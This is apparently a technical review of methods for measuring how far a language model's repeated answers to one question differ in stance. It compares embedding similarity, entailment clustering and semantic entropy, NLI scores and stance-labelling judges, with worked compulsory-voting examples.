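Topical collapse probably matters less for answers sampled from one prompt, since they are all about the same subject. A more relevant concern is that none of these models was trained to compare two long answers. It is safer to use a model to compare each answer with two statements, one for each side. Ghafouri and colleagues do this for politicians' tweets, using "abortion is murder" and "abortion is healthcare". This gives each text a stance label, from which a researcher can compute stance entropy, but the researcher must choose the target and the statements in advance.

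### How similar are different answers to one prompt?

Most published diversity scores come from ordinary embedding models. Interpreting them requires knowing how similar two answers are when they share a prompt and nothing else of substance. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tried to measure this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026).

They were responding to *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper in which Jiang and colleagues argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. The paper treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and its baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more similar than that because they share a topic. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on doubling the oxygen in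 the air, for example, would differ whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline made of pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. For the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. They built the baseline in two ways, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models.

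The geometric version covers 50 prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the answers to each prompt by their vectors, then kept only pairs from different clusters. This is partly circular, because the clusters and the similarities come from the same vectors. For the 34 prompts where the main algorithm failed to find usable clusters, they used another that divided the answers into five groups. When they used three or eight groups instead, the median stayed between 0.715 and 0.728.

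The other version covers 15 prompts and groups the answers with a language model instead of embeddings. The model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers per prompt and assigned each to one core idea. Schaeffer and colleagues then computed the similarity of pairs of answers with different core ideas.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
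| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |

About 0.05% of pairs of answers to different prompts score above 0.8. Sharing a prompt therefore accounts for most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8, the supposed sign of convergence, even when the ideas differ.

The typical similarity of answer pairs from different clusters also varied widely between prompts, from 0.26 for one to 0.90 for another. No single threshold can therefore suit every question, and differences in average distance between questions may mostly reflect how tightly each question constrains its answers.

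Schaeffer and colleagues then tested how well cosine similarity predicts whether two answers express the same idea. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same idea has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair with different ideas. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The median across the 15 prompts was 0.727, which means that the pair with different ideas had the higher similarity about 27% of the time. The AUC was 0.777 when they used the geometric clusters instead of the labelled ideas, but the circularity probably inflates this figure.

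Some evidence of convergence remains under the stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8 with min-p sampling. That is 1.9 times the share for pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times the share for pairs with different labelled ideas. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of answers, but gaps this large suggest that many of the original pairs did express the same idea.

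How human answers compare is unknown. Human writers also call time a river, so people answering the same prompts might produce similarities just as high. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers on three prompts, but did not use the submissions as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without human answers, they also could not tell whether the models' shared writing style raises the similarity of different ideas. Style adds little similarity when the topics differ, since pairs of answers to different prompts had a median similarity of 0.111 within one model and 0.109 across models.

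Nobody in this study labelled answers as for or against a proposition, and answers with different ideas do not necessarily take different stances. Two opposite answers on compulsory voting may discuss exactly the same considerations, unlike a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, so the baseline for opposite stances could well be higher than 0.72. A researcher would have to measure it for each question by comparing answers already known to take opposite sides.

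### When the average hides a split

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors about twelve topics from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had found for other models. Schaeffer and colleagues note that such an average can result either from mild rephrasings or from one dominant idea with a few exceptions.

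A set of answers that all take the same stance can have the same mean similarity as a set that is split. Suppose ten answers all support compulsory voting and every pair has a similarity of 0.80. In another set of ten, eight support it and two oppose it. Pairs on the same side have a similarity of 0.855 and pairs on opposite sides have a similarity of 0.70, so the mean over all pairs is also about 0.80.

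| Set of ten answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Effective number of stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one side | 0.20 | 2.38 | 1.00 |
| Eight for, two against | 0.20 | 2.28 | 1.65 |

The mean distance is the same for both sets, and the Vendi Score is slightly lower for the set that contains a disagreement. These similarities are invented but well within the range Schaeffer and colleagues observed. In this example, the embedding model at least separates the two sides, which ordinary models often fail to do.

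### The case for embeddings

Embeddings save time when there are many sentences to compare. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a small language model takes 32 milliseconds to compare two sentences, so comparing all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 sentences would take about four and a half hours. Embedding each sentence once and then computing the distances takes less than five minutes. The time saved is trivial for ten answers, which form only 45 pairs. There is also no such saving over labeling each answer's stance toward a fixed target, because that too takes one model call per answer.

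Embedding scores also don't require categories. For a question such as how a country might raise turnout, there may be no obvious list of positions, but an embedding score can still show that one set of answers is more spread out than another. Such comparisons seem to have some value, since across the twelve metaphor topics, the order by embedding spread had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.69 with the order by labelled ideas.

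The results were also similar when the embedding model changed. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the plain request for a metaphor in five ways, such as telling the language model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. They compared each new wording with the plain one on 108 combinations of topic, score and level of analysis. The new wordings scored higher in 80% to 92% of the comparisons with an OpenAI embedding model, and in 82% to 96% with a Google one. The poet wording was strongest with both.

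Two embedding models can give similar results and still measure the wrong thing, since both may have learned to favour topic and vocabulary. Under the poet wording, the answers' effective rank (a relative of the Vendi Score that first subtracts the average vector) rose from 44 to 120, while the effective number of labelled ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0. The change in labelled ideas was not statistically significant, although the labeller could not place many of the answers.

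The choice of score can matter more than the choice of embedding model. The topic of time was the least varied of the twelve by mean pairwise distance within each model, but the second most varied by effective rank, because the answers clustered tightly around the river metaphor while their small differences pointed in many directions.

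## How does entailment clustering group answers, and are the groups stances?

Unlike cosine similarity, entailment models, also called natural language inference (NLI) models, have a label for disagreement. Such a model takes two texts and labels the first as entailing the second (if the first is true, the second must be too), contradicting it, or being neutral toward it. "Voting should be compulsory" contradicts "Voting should not be compulsory", although the two differ by only one word.

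Entailment can hold in only one direction. "Require voting, because turnout matters" entails "Require voting", but "Require voting" doesn't entail that turnout matters. Two answers that entail each other mean the same thing, so researchers can group sampled answers by checking for entailment in both directions.

### The algorithm step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced this kind of clustering for question answering. They wanted to measure how unsure a language model is about a fact. An entropy over whole answers treats "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as competitors, so a model can look unsure when it is only choosing between phrasings. Their procedure groups such answers first:

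1. Sample several answers to the same question. They mostly used ten.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, running the entailment model in both directions.
4. If both labels are "entailment", add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster matches, open a new one.
5. When every answer has a place, compute the entropy of the distribution over clusters.

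Their entailment model was a version of DeBERTa, a text classifier much smaller than the language models that wrote the answers. They put the question in front of each answer before comparing the answers, because a short answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own. After the question "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

The result is the semantic entropy, which is Shannon entropy with the clusters as categories. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it:

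$$p(c) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.94, which is an effective number of about 2.6 answers. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the Paris cluster has probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33, and the effective number falls to 1.4.

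Companies often do not reveal the probabilities of their models' answers, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also used a discrete version in which $p(c)$ is the share of sampled answers in the cluster. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, report that the two versions give nearly the same distribution on short factual answers.

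For long answers to contested questions, counting the answers in each group is safer than weighting them by probability. The probability of a whole answer shrinks exponentially with its length. If each extra token has a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight, whatever position it takes. Truncation samplers also draw from a rescaled distribution, which counts reflect but the model's original probabilities do not.

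Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as "arbitrary and incorrect generations". A model that has not learned a fact tends to give a different answer each time. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question from a 30-billion-parameter model. The ten answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that the method will not detect mistakes that a model makes consistently.

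McCabe and colleagues suggest that scores like semantic entropy are better understood as indicators of semantic diversity than as measures of factual error. A high score on a contested question is therefore not a warning sign, and it is reasonable to try these scores on opinions. But this doesn't establish whether the clusters correspond to stances.

### Four clusters for one stance

Set A consists of four answers in favour of compulsory voting. With a perfect entailment model, the algorithm places them as follows.

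| Answer in set A | Why it opens a new cluster |
|---|---|
| Yes, everyone ought to vote. | It is the first answer. |
| Turnout matters, so require it. | The earlier answer does not entail that turnout matters. |
| Compulsory voting is fair. | No earlier answer entails that it is fair. |
| The law should oblige citizens to cast ballots. | It gives no reason, and a legal duty does not entail a moral one. |

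Set A's four clusters of equal size give 2 bits. Set B contains "Voting should be compulsory" twice and "Voting should not be compulsory" twice, which gives two clusters and 1 bit. Semantic entropy is therefore higher for the set with one stance than for the set with two, as was the count of distinct sentences. A classifier that used the question as context might merge the first and last answers in set A, but that would still leave three clusters and 1.5 bits, more than set B.

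The method works as intended on both sets, grouping answers by their whole meaning. A typical opinion includes a position and a reason. "Require voting, because turnout matters" and "Require voting, because shared duties are fair" both entail "Require voting", but neither entails the other.

Entailment clusters are therefore subdivisions of stances. Two answers with the same meaning must take the same stance toward any target, so a perfect classifier never puts opposite stances in one cluster. In that case the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

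$$H(\text{clusters}) = H(\text{stances}) + H(\text{clusters} \mid \text{stances})$$

The last term is the average entropy of the clusters within each stance, weighted by how common the stance is. For set A the sum is 0 + 2 = 2 bits, and for set B it is 1 + 0 = 1 bit. If a sampler raises semantic entropy by half a bit, the model may be changing sides more often, or it may only be giving more reasons for the same side.

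When semantic entropy is zero, all the answers mean the same thing, so they take the same stance and the stance entropy is also zero.

### Looser rules for merging

Relaxing the rule would let answers with the same stance but different reasons join the same cluster. One option is to accept entailment in one direction, as long as the other direction is not a contradiction. Then "Require voting, because turnout matters" can join "Require voting".

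Whether accepting entailment in only one direction helps depends on which answer comes first. Suppose the sample contains "Require voting" and two versions of it that add different reasons. If the bare statement comes first, both of the others join its cluster because they entail it, and the entropy is 0. If the two answers with reasons come first, each starts its own cluster, the bare statement joins one of them, and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

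One-way entailment can also put answers with opposing stances in the same cluster. "Compulsory voting raises turnout, so introduce it" and "Compulsory voting raises turnout, but it violates liberty" both entail "Compulsory voting raises turnout". If a cluster starts with an answer that makes only this shared claim, the other two answers both join it, even though one supports compulsory voting and the other opposes it.

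A more radical option is to merge any two answers that don't contradict each other. This gives the right result in the example, where set A becomes one cluster with 0 bits and set B remains two clusters with 1 bit. But answers can contradict each other without differing in stance, or the reverse.

| Pair of answers | Same stance? | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| "It would raise turnout, so yes." / "It would not raise turnout, but voting is a duty, so yes." | Yes | Yes |
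| "Compulsory voting is fair." / "Fines for staying at home hurt the poor most." | No | No |
| "Voting should be compulsory." / "There are good arguments on both sides." | No | No |

Balanced answers cause the most trouble, and language models write many of them. If the balanced answer in the last row comes first and represents the cluster, answers for and against the proposal both join it, so a set with three different stances scores 0 bits. *HEDGE* (2025), which measures uncertainty in answers about images, uses contradiction more cautiously. It still requires mutual entailment for a merge and adds a contradiction filter to keep antonyms apart.

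Another approach compares only the core claim of each answer. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, has a language model group answers that share a core clinical idea, such as a diagnosis or a drug, even if they differ in explanation or level of detail. The study leaves a large-scale check of these groupings to future work.

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) applied a similar rule to something much closer to stance. It compared six vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and looked for topics on which one model's answers were unusually uniform and differed from the others'. A language model, instructed to go by core meaning, decided whether two answers entailed each other. The method flagged 142 cases, including one model's uniformly pro-feminist answers about feminism. In 96% of the flagged cases, all of the model's answers fell into a single cluster.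 Four human reviewers confirmed 137 of the 142 by majority vote.

That result supports inferring a single stance from zero entropy, or at least a single way of answering, since some of the flagged models were uniform because they refused to answer. It provides little evidence about whether answers that fall into several clusters differ in stance or in the reasons given. The reviewers checked only flagged cases, so the number of uniform stances the method missed is unknown.

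The most direct version of this idea extracts a short answer from each text before clustering. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a language model asked for the capital of Australia correctly named Canberra several times but added invented details about its region and history. Because of these details, the answers no longer entailed each other, and the entropy was close to its maximum. Clustering only the extracted answers solved the problem.

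For "Should voting be compulsory?", the extracted answer would be yes, no or undecided, so set A would score 0 bits and set B 1 bit. But extracting those answers is already stance labelling, with the question as the target, and clustering three possible words adds nothing. For an open question, such as how to raise turnout, the core claim is unclear. "Require voting, and fine people who stay away" and "Require voting, and hold elections on a Sunday" share a core claim only if the researcher decides that the requirement is the core.

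### Scoring the contradictions directly

*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses the three labels without forming clusters. Its NLI Diversity score compares every pair of answers in both directions, adds 1 for each contradiction, subtracts 1 for each entailment and counts each neutral label as 0.

Set B has four answers and therefore 12 ordered pairs. Eight are contradictions between the two sides and four are entailments between identical sentences, so the set scores 8 − 4 = 4. Set A scores 0 if the model labels every pair neutral, and below 0 if the model finds some one-way entailments. NLI Diversity therefore correctly ranks Set B above Set A.

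It does so only because neutral pairs score 0. Stasaski and Hearst also tried a variant that scores a neutral pair as 1, like a contradiction. Under that rule, an all-neutral set A scores 12 and set B still scores 4.

The scores were tested on the Reddit replies from two tests by Tevet and Berant. The decoding test varies temperature, and the content test varies what the replies say. A third variant weights each label by the entailment model's confidence in it.

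| Score | Correlation in decoding test | Correlation in content test |
|---|---|---|
| NLI Diversity | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Neutral counted as diverse | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The confidence-weighted score came very close to the human raters' 0.63 on the content test, but Sentence-BERT reached 0.59, and the differences are within the margin of error. Counting neutral pairs as diverse makes the score follow temperature more closely and content much less, the same trade-off as with distinct-n. This suggests that many of the extra neutral pairs at higher temperatures differ in ways that people would not call differences in content.

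Some of the varied replies in the content test differ in something like stance, although nobody labelled the replies' positions. In one example that Stasaski and Hearst print, one reply agrees with the previous speaker and another tells the speaker to be less judgemental.

The score has a flaw as a measure of stance, which doesn't show up in sets A and B. Ten answers that all support compulsory voting, each for a different reason, score 0 because all 90 ordered pairs are neutral. Ten short answers, eight saying "Voting should be compulsory" and two saying the opposite, have 32 contradictions and 58 entailments, so they score −26. The set with the disagreement scores lower because entailments between repeated answers reduce the score.

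Counting contradictions alone would rank these two sets correctly, with 32 against 0. In the content test, however, the number of contradictions correlated with human ratings of diversity at only 0.46, while the number of entailments correlated at −0.65. This is what one would expect if people treat disagreement as only one of several ways replies can differ, so these correlations don't show whether counting contradictions works for stance.

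### Order and chains

All of these examples assume that the entailment model is always right. Real models make mistakes, and the clustering algorithm can magnify them.

True sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier's judgements are not transitive, because it sometimes accepts pairs that are only nearly equivalent. The clusters can then depend on the order of the answers, even under the strict rule. Kuhn and colleagues found no noticeable problem with short factual answers, since it was usually clear whether two answers matched. Opinions can differ by smaller degrees. Answers can run from "Voting must be compulsory" through "Voting should probably be compulsory" to "There is something to be said for compulsory voting", where each is close in meaning to the next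 although the first and last differ greatly.

*HEDGE* and Liao and colleagues avoid the dependence on order by treating the answers as a network. They link every two answers that entail each other and count each connected group as a cluster. But a single wrong link can join two large groups. Suppose that five answers are for and five against, all worded so that each side forms one cluster. There are 25 pairs with one answer from each side. If the classifier wrongly links 2% of such pairs, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong link is about 40%, and a single wrong link would merge the two clusters and reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.

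*Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of short answers that an entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Using the entailment model instead of simple text matching also made agreement between answers a slightly worse predictor of correctness.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* that merging distinct meanings makes the entropy too low, while splitting paraphrases makes it too high. The two kinds of error may cancel on average, but a researcher comparing samplers can't count on that, because the classifier may make different errors on each sampler's answers.

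### What confuses an entailment model

Answer length is one cause of wrong splits. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) measured how several models compare answers to factual questions, using 1,000 pairs for each test. The scores below are average similarities.

| Model and pairs compared | Average similarity | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
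| Entailment model, correct answers of very different length | 0.29 | High |
| Entailment model, full sentence and bare answer such as "Paris" | 0.27 | High |
| Sentence embedding, correct answer and copy with the key fact changed | 0.91 | Low |
| Language model's internal representation, contradictory answers with the same ending | 0.87 | Low |

The entailment models tended to separate answers that agreed, while the embeddings tended to group answers that disagreed. The table does not show which kind of model is better overall, because Hoche and colleagues chose each kind of pair to expose a particular weakness. The entailment result is still a concern when comparing samplers, because a sampler that makes answers vary more in length may raise semantic entropy even though the model keeps giving the same answer.

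Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder for the purpose, which converts each answer and its question together into a vector. They sampled many answers to factual questions from Llama-3.1-8B, had another language model mark them as correct or incorrect, and trained the encoder to place two correct answers closer together than a correct and an incorrect one. Replacing the usual comparison with this encoder improved detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings. The best version had a 76% chance of rating a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, compared with 68% for the strongest existing method.

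They train on the assumption that all correct answers to a question are equivalent, but the question of whether voting should be compulsory has no correct answer. A researcher could replace the labels "correct" and "incorrect" with "for" and "against", but would then need training data labelled by stance. Ghafouri and colleagues did something close to this with arguments from Kialo.

Short answers such as "Yes" make no sense without the question, but including it can also cause errors. Kuhn and colleagues included it successfully, but in *Evaluating Escalation Signals*, putting each answer into a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" made the entailment model reject even nearly identical pairs, probably because the template looked unlike the sentences in its training data. Rewriting every answer as a complete statement before the comparison avoids having to decide whether to include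 the question.

Negation matters more when grouping stances than when grouping trivia answers. An entailment model that relied on shared words would merge "Voting should be compulsory" with "Voting should not be compulsory". One that treated "not" as a sign of contradiction would separate "Voting should be compulsory" from "Voting should not be optional", even though both support compulsory voting. Kuhn and colleagues hand-checked their classifier on 300 samples from each of two question sets and found it 92.7% and about 95% accurate. The reference answers in one set were mostly single words or very short phrases, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the classifier handles negated opinions. Researchers should test an entailment model on pairs like the two above before using it to group stances.

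The entailment classifier's accuracy depends on the sampling temperature, which is the most serious problem for a study of samplers. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 and checked 100 of the classifier's decisions, only 61% were right. Many of the answers had become nonsensical combinations of words from the text that accompanied the question. If a researcher compared top-p and min-p at this temperature, and min-p kept the answers more coherent, the classifier would make fewer mistakes on the min-p answers. The two samplers could then differ in semantic entropy even if the language model took each position equally often under both. The 61% figure does not separate wrong merges from wrong splits, so we can't tell from it which sampler would benefit.

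### Agreement with human groupings

McCabe and colleagues compared several clustering methods with a human annotator's groupings. The annotator sorted answers by meaning, using 100 answers sampled from GPT-4o-mini for each of 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". The table covers the questions for which the annotator found at least two meanings.

| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
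|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by a language model | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment, judged by an NLI model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings, automatic density | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

All three measures have a maximum of 1. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the annotator both group together or both separate. The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only grouped pairs. It is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of the method's grouped pairs that the annotator also grouped, and the share of the annotator's grouped pairs that the method also grouped. Normalised mutual information measures how much information one grouping gives about the other.

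Entailment clustering does not clearly outperform the best embedding methods here, but it needs no radius, the distance within which the embedding methods treat answers as neighbours. A poorly chosen radius can ruin the result, and a researcher without human groupings has no easy way to find a good one. The NLI model in the table was not given the question, but it did roughly as well as the language model and was cheaper, so McCabe and colleagues used it for the rest of their study.

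At a pairwise agreement of about 0.85, the method and the annotator disagree on roughly one pair in seven. These answers were also easy to group, because continents have different names and naming one doesn't require a reason or a negation. Opinions on compulsory voting would probably produce more disagreement, both between the method and the annotator and between annotators. McCabe and colleagues also found that ten samples tend to miss some of the meanings a model can produce, which makes the entropy too low, and they propose a correction.

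### Splitting long answers into claims

Two whole essays almost never entail each other, since each will contain something the other lacks. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an alternative that scores the relevance of each sentence and works better on long texts, but it too was designed to detect uncertainty. According to the news site The Decoder, Farquhar and colleagues handled longer texts by averaging the entropies of questions about single facts.

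For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) collected 1.7 million responses from 27 language models on 155 topics, using 200 different prompts per topic. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to split each response into individual claims, three sentences at a time, which produced about 70 million claims.

They clustered the claims by mutual entailment, with two changes to the algorithm. A claim joins a cluster if it and any one member entail each other, rather than only if it matches the first member. To save time, they also compared each claim only with those an embedding model rated most similar. Matching any one member can link claims into chains, so they then split the larger clusters with a distance-based method.

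The final score is the Hill-Shannon diversity, another name for the effective number, computed from the share of claims in each cluster. Wright and colleagues chose it over plain entropy because its ratios are meaningful, so a model with twice the score is effectively twice as diverse.

They checked both steps with language-model judges, which they had first compared with human ratings.

| Step and measure | Result |
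|---|---|
| Quality of extracted claims, from 1 to 5 | 4.69 |
| Relevant claims missed per passage | 0.25 |
| Quality of clusters, from 1 to 5 | 4.17 |
| Claims wrongly left out of a cluster | 13.79% |

The clustering scores call for some caution because people did not agree very well on what a good cluster is. Two human annotators rated the quality of the same 100 clusters, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the final human ratings, after a third annotator had settled the ties. The annotators agreed better on whether a cluster was missing a claim, at 87%. Leaving claims out of clusters where they belong tends to raise the diversity score, since the same claim is then counted as several.

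Wright and colleagues also tried an extraction prompt that missed only 0.06 claims per passage, but chose the one that missed 0.25 because its claims were slightly more accurate. That choice is sensible for a study of facts, but when measuring stance it could miss an answer's position entirely, since a long answer may state its position in a single sentence.

They studied the range of facts that models convey, and claims are the right unit for that. They found that newer models were generally more diverse, though every system was less diverse than a set of web search results. For stance, splitting answers into claims brings back the problem of set A. Suppose that two essays both claim that compulsory voting raises turnout and that its fines hurt the poor, but one concludes that voting should be compulsory and the other that it should not. Their six claims form four clusters, and the effective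 number is 3.8. If two essays instead both favour compulsory voting but each give two reasons that the other does not, their six claims form five clusters, and the effective number is higher, at 4.8.

The two essays that agree score higher because each essay's conclusion is only one of its three claims. A researcher could instead use opinion extraction, which keeps only the statements that judge the proposal and leaves out the facts that both sides accept. In this example, that would leave opposite conclusions for the first pair of essays and matching ones for the second.

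## How do classifiers and language-model judges assign stances?

Entailment clusters are usually narrower than stances because an answer's meaning includes its reasons. It is more direct to have a model assign the stances. Some researchers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled. Others prompt a large language model to act as a stance judge. A judge needs no training data, but researchers still need some human labels to measure its accuracy.

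The model can label one answer at a time, compare two answers, or extract the separate opinions in each answer for the researcher to group. This choice can change how many stances the researcher counts in the same set of answers.

### Labelling one answer at a time

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measures which side language models take on political issues when people ask for help with writing. It combines 212 issues with request templates such as "write a blog about", all drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Eight models wrote about 25 million texts in response, too many for people to label.

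To find a reliable judge, two of the researchers labelled the same 500 texts by hand, and a third settled the only 14 on which they disagreed. Then 13 language models labelled the same texts, each with eight different instructions. There were five labels for a text's stance on the issue in the prompt, and one for refusals.

| Label | What the text does | Share of the 500 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlights only positive aspects | 27.4% |
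| 2 | Highlights mostly positive aspects, with a brief mention of the other side | 12.6% |
| 3 | Is neutral or gives a balanced view | 18.6% |
| 4 | Highlights mostly negative aspects, with a brief mention of the other side | 11.2% |
| 5 | Highlights only negative aspects | 18.2% |
| Refusal | Declines to write about the issue | 12.0% |

Their instructions ran to as many as 380 words. A shorter one for the voting example might read:

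> The text below answers the question "Should voting be compulsory?" Decide what position it takes on the claim "Voting should be compulsory". Go by its overall verdict, not by how many arguments it gives for each side. Reply "for", "against", "mixed" if it weighs both sides without choosing, "unclear" if it gives no clue to a position, or "refusal" if it declines to answer.

With this instruction, the judge labels an answer's verdict, while the IssueBench labels describe which aspects of an issue a text highlights. An answer could describe the benefits of compulsory voting for nine sentences and conclude in the tenth that liberty matters more. It would be mostly positive on the IssueBench scale, although its stance is against compulsory voting. The short instruction also separates balanced answers from answers with no detectable position, which share label 3 in IssueBench.

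### How good is a macro F1 of 0.77?

Röttger and colleagues scored the judges by macro F1, which combines two kinds of success. For a label such as "against", precision is the share of the answers with that label that really are against. Recall is the share of the answers really against that received the label. The F1 score for the label is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

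and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels.

Macro F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are for compulsory voting and 10 are against, and that a useless judge labels all of them "for". Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 score is 0.95 on the "for" label and 0 on the "against" label, so its macro F1 is only 0.47. A study of stance diversity needs this stricter score, because a judge that misses the few dissenting answers makes the sample look unanimous.

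The best judge was Llama 3.1 70B, with a macro F1 of 0.77. In most of its errors, it confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook a positive text for a negative one or the reverse. When Röttger and colleagues merged "only" with "mostly" on each side, the score rose to 0.88. Part of that rise comes from having four labels instead of six, which makes the task easier, but 0.88 is more relevant to a researcher who just wants to know which side each answer takes.

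Language models often hedge, so the border between "only" and "mostly" matters for anyone who uses the full scale. Röttger and colleagues also asked for texts about each issue being good, such as "capitalism being good". For 77 of the 212 issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts were mostly positive rather than only positive.

For the three strongest judges, the wording of the instruction affected the scores much more than the choice of model did.

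| Judge | Worst of eight instructions | Best of eight instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

All 13 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. The table is still a good reason to test several instructions on hand-labelled answers before trusting one. The top score is probably a little too high, because Röttger and colleagues chose the best of 104 combinations using the same 500 texts they scored it on.

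In the best instruction as printed, the description of label 4 says that a text stressing the negative side and ending with a brief mention of the positive side is a core example of "2". This is presumably a copying error from the description of label 2. If the judge received the instruction in this form, the mistake had little effect on its labels.

A study of repeated answers would need to change two features of the IssueBench set-up. The judge ran at temperature 1, so it could label the same text differently on different runs. This hardly affects an average over thousands of texts, but if ten answers all take one side, a single wrong label would make them appear to disagree. The stance shares also pool answers to a thousand different request templates, so they measure a model's general tendency on an issue, not how much its answers to any one prompt vary.

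*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that language-model judges' own values can influence an evaluation, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests reporting disagreement between judges as part of the result. In the voting example, a researcher could have several judges label the same ten answers and report the stance entropy for each judge. If one judge finds two dissenting answers and another finds none, averaging their results would hide the disagreement.

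### Asking whether two answers are equivalent

*NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compares answers with each other instead of with a target, to measure how many useful alternatives a user gets by sending a model the same request several times. It counts two answers as functionally different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are therefore equivalent.

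The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, then trained a DeBERTa classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier agreed with the human label on 79% of the test pairs, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Its F1 score was 0.811 on one of the two labels, which, combined with the 79% agreement, implies a macro F1 of about 0.79. Guessing does much better with two labels than with the six that the IssueBench judge uses, so these results are not evidence that the classifier is more accurate than that judge.

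The program counts the different answers in a set by grouping them much as Kuhn and colleagues do in entailment clustering, but it uses this classifier to decide whether two answers count as the same. It compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing class instead of the first member. The score, called distinct, is the final number of classes. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 classes per ten answers sampled at temperature 1, and Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74.

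Errors can add up because the program compares each answer with several others. If ten answers were all equivalent but the classifier wrongly separated one pair in five, independently each time, they would form about two classes on average instead of one.

### Something new or the other side?

An instruction that follows the NoveltyBench definition might read:

> Here are two answers to the question "Should voting be compulsory?" Would someone who has read one of them gain anything useful from reading the other? Reply "yes" or "no".

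To compare stances, the instruction would have to ask something else:

> Here are two answers to the question "Should voting be compulsory?" Do they take the same position on the claim "Voting should be compulsory"? Ignore differences in reasons, wording and length. Reply "same" or "different".

The replies to these two instructions can differ in both directions.

| Pair of answers | Would a reader gain something? | Same side? |
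|---|---|---|
| "Voting should be compulsory." / "The law should oblige citizens to vote." | No | Yes |
| "Require voting, because turnout matters." / "Require voting, because shared duties are fair." | Yes | Yes |
| "Voting should be compulsory." / "Voting should not be compulsory." | Yes | No |
| Two long answers that discuss the same arguments at length and end with opposite verdicts | Very little | No |

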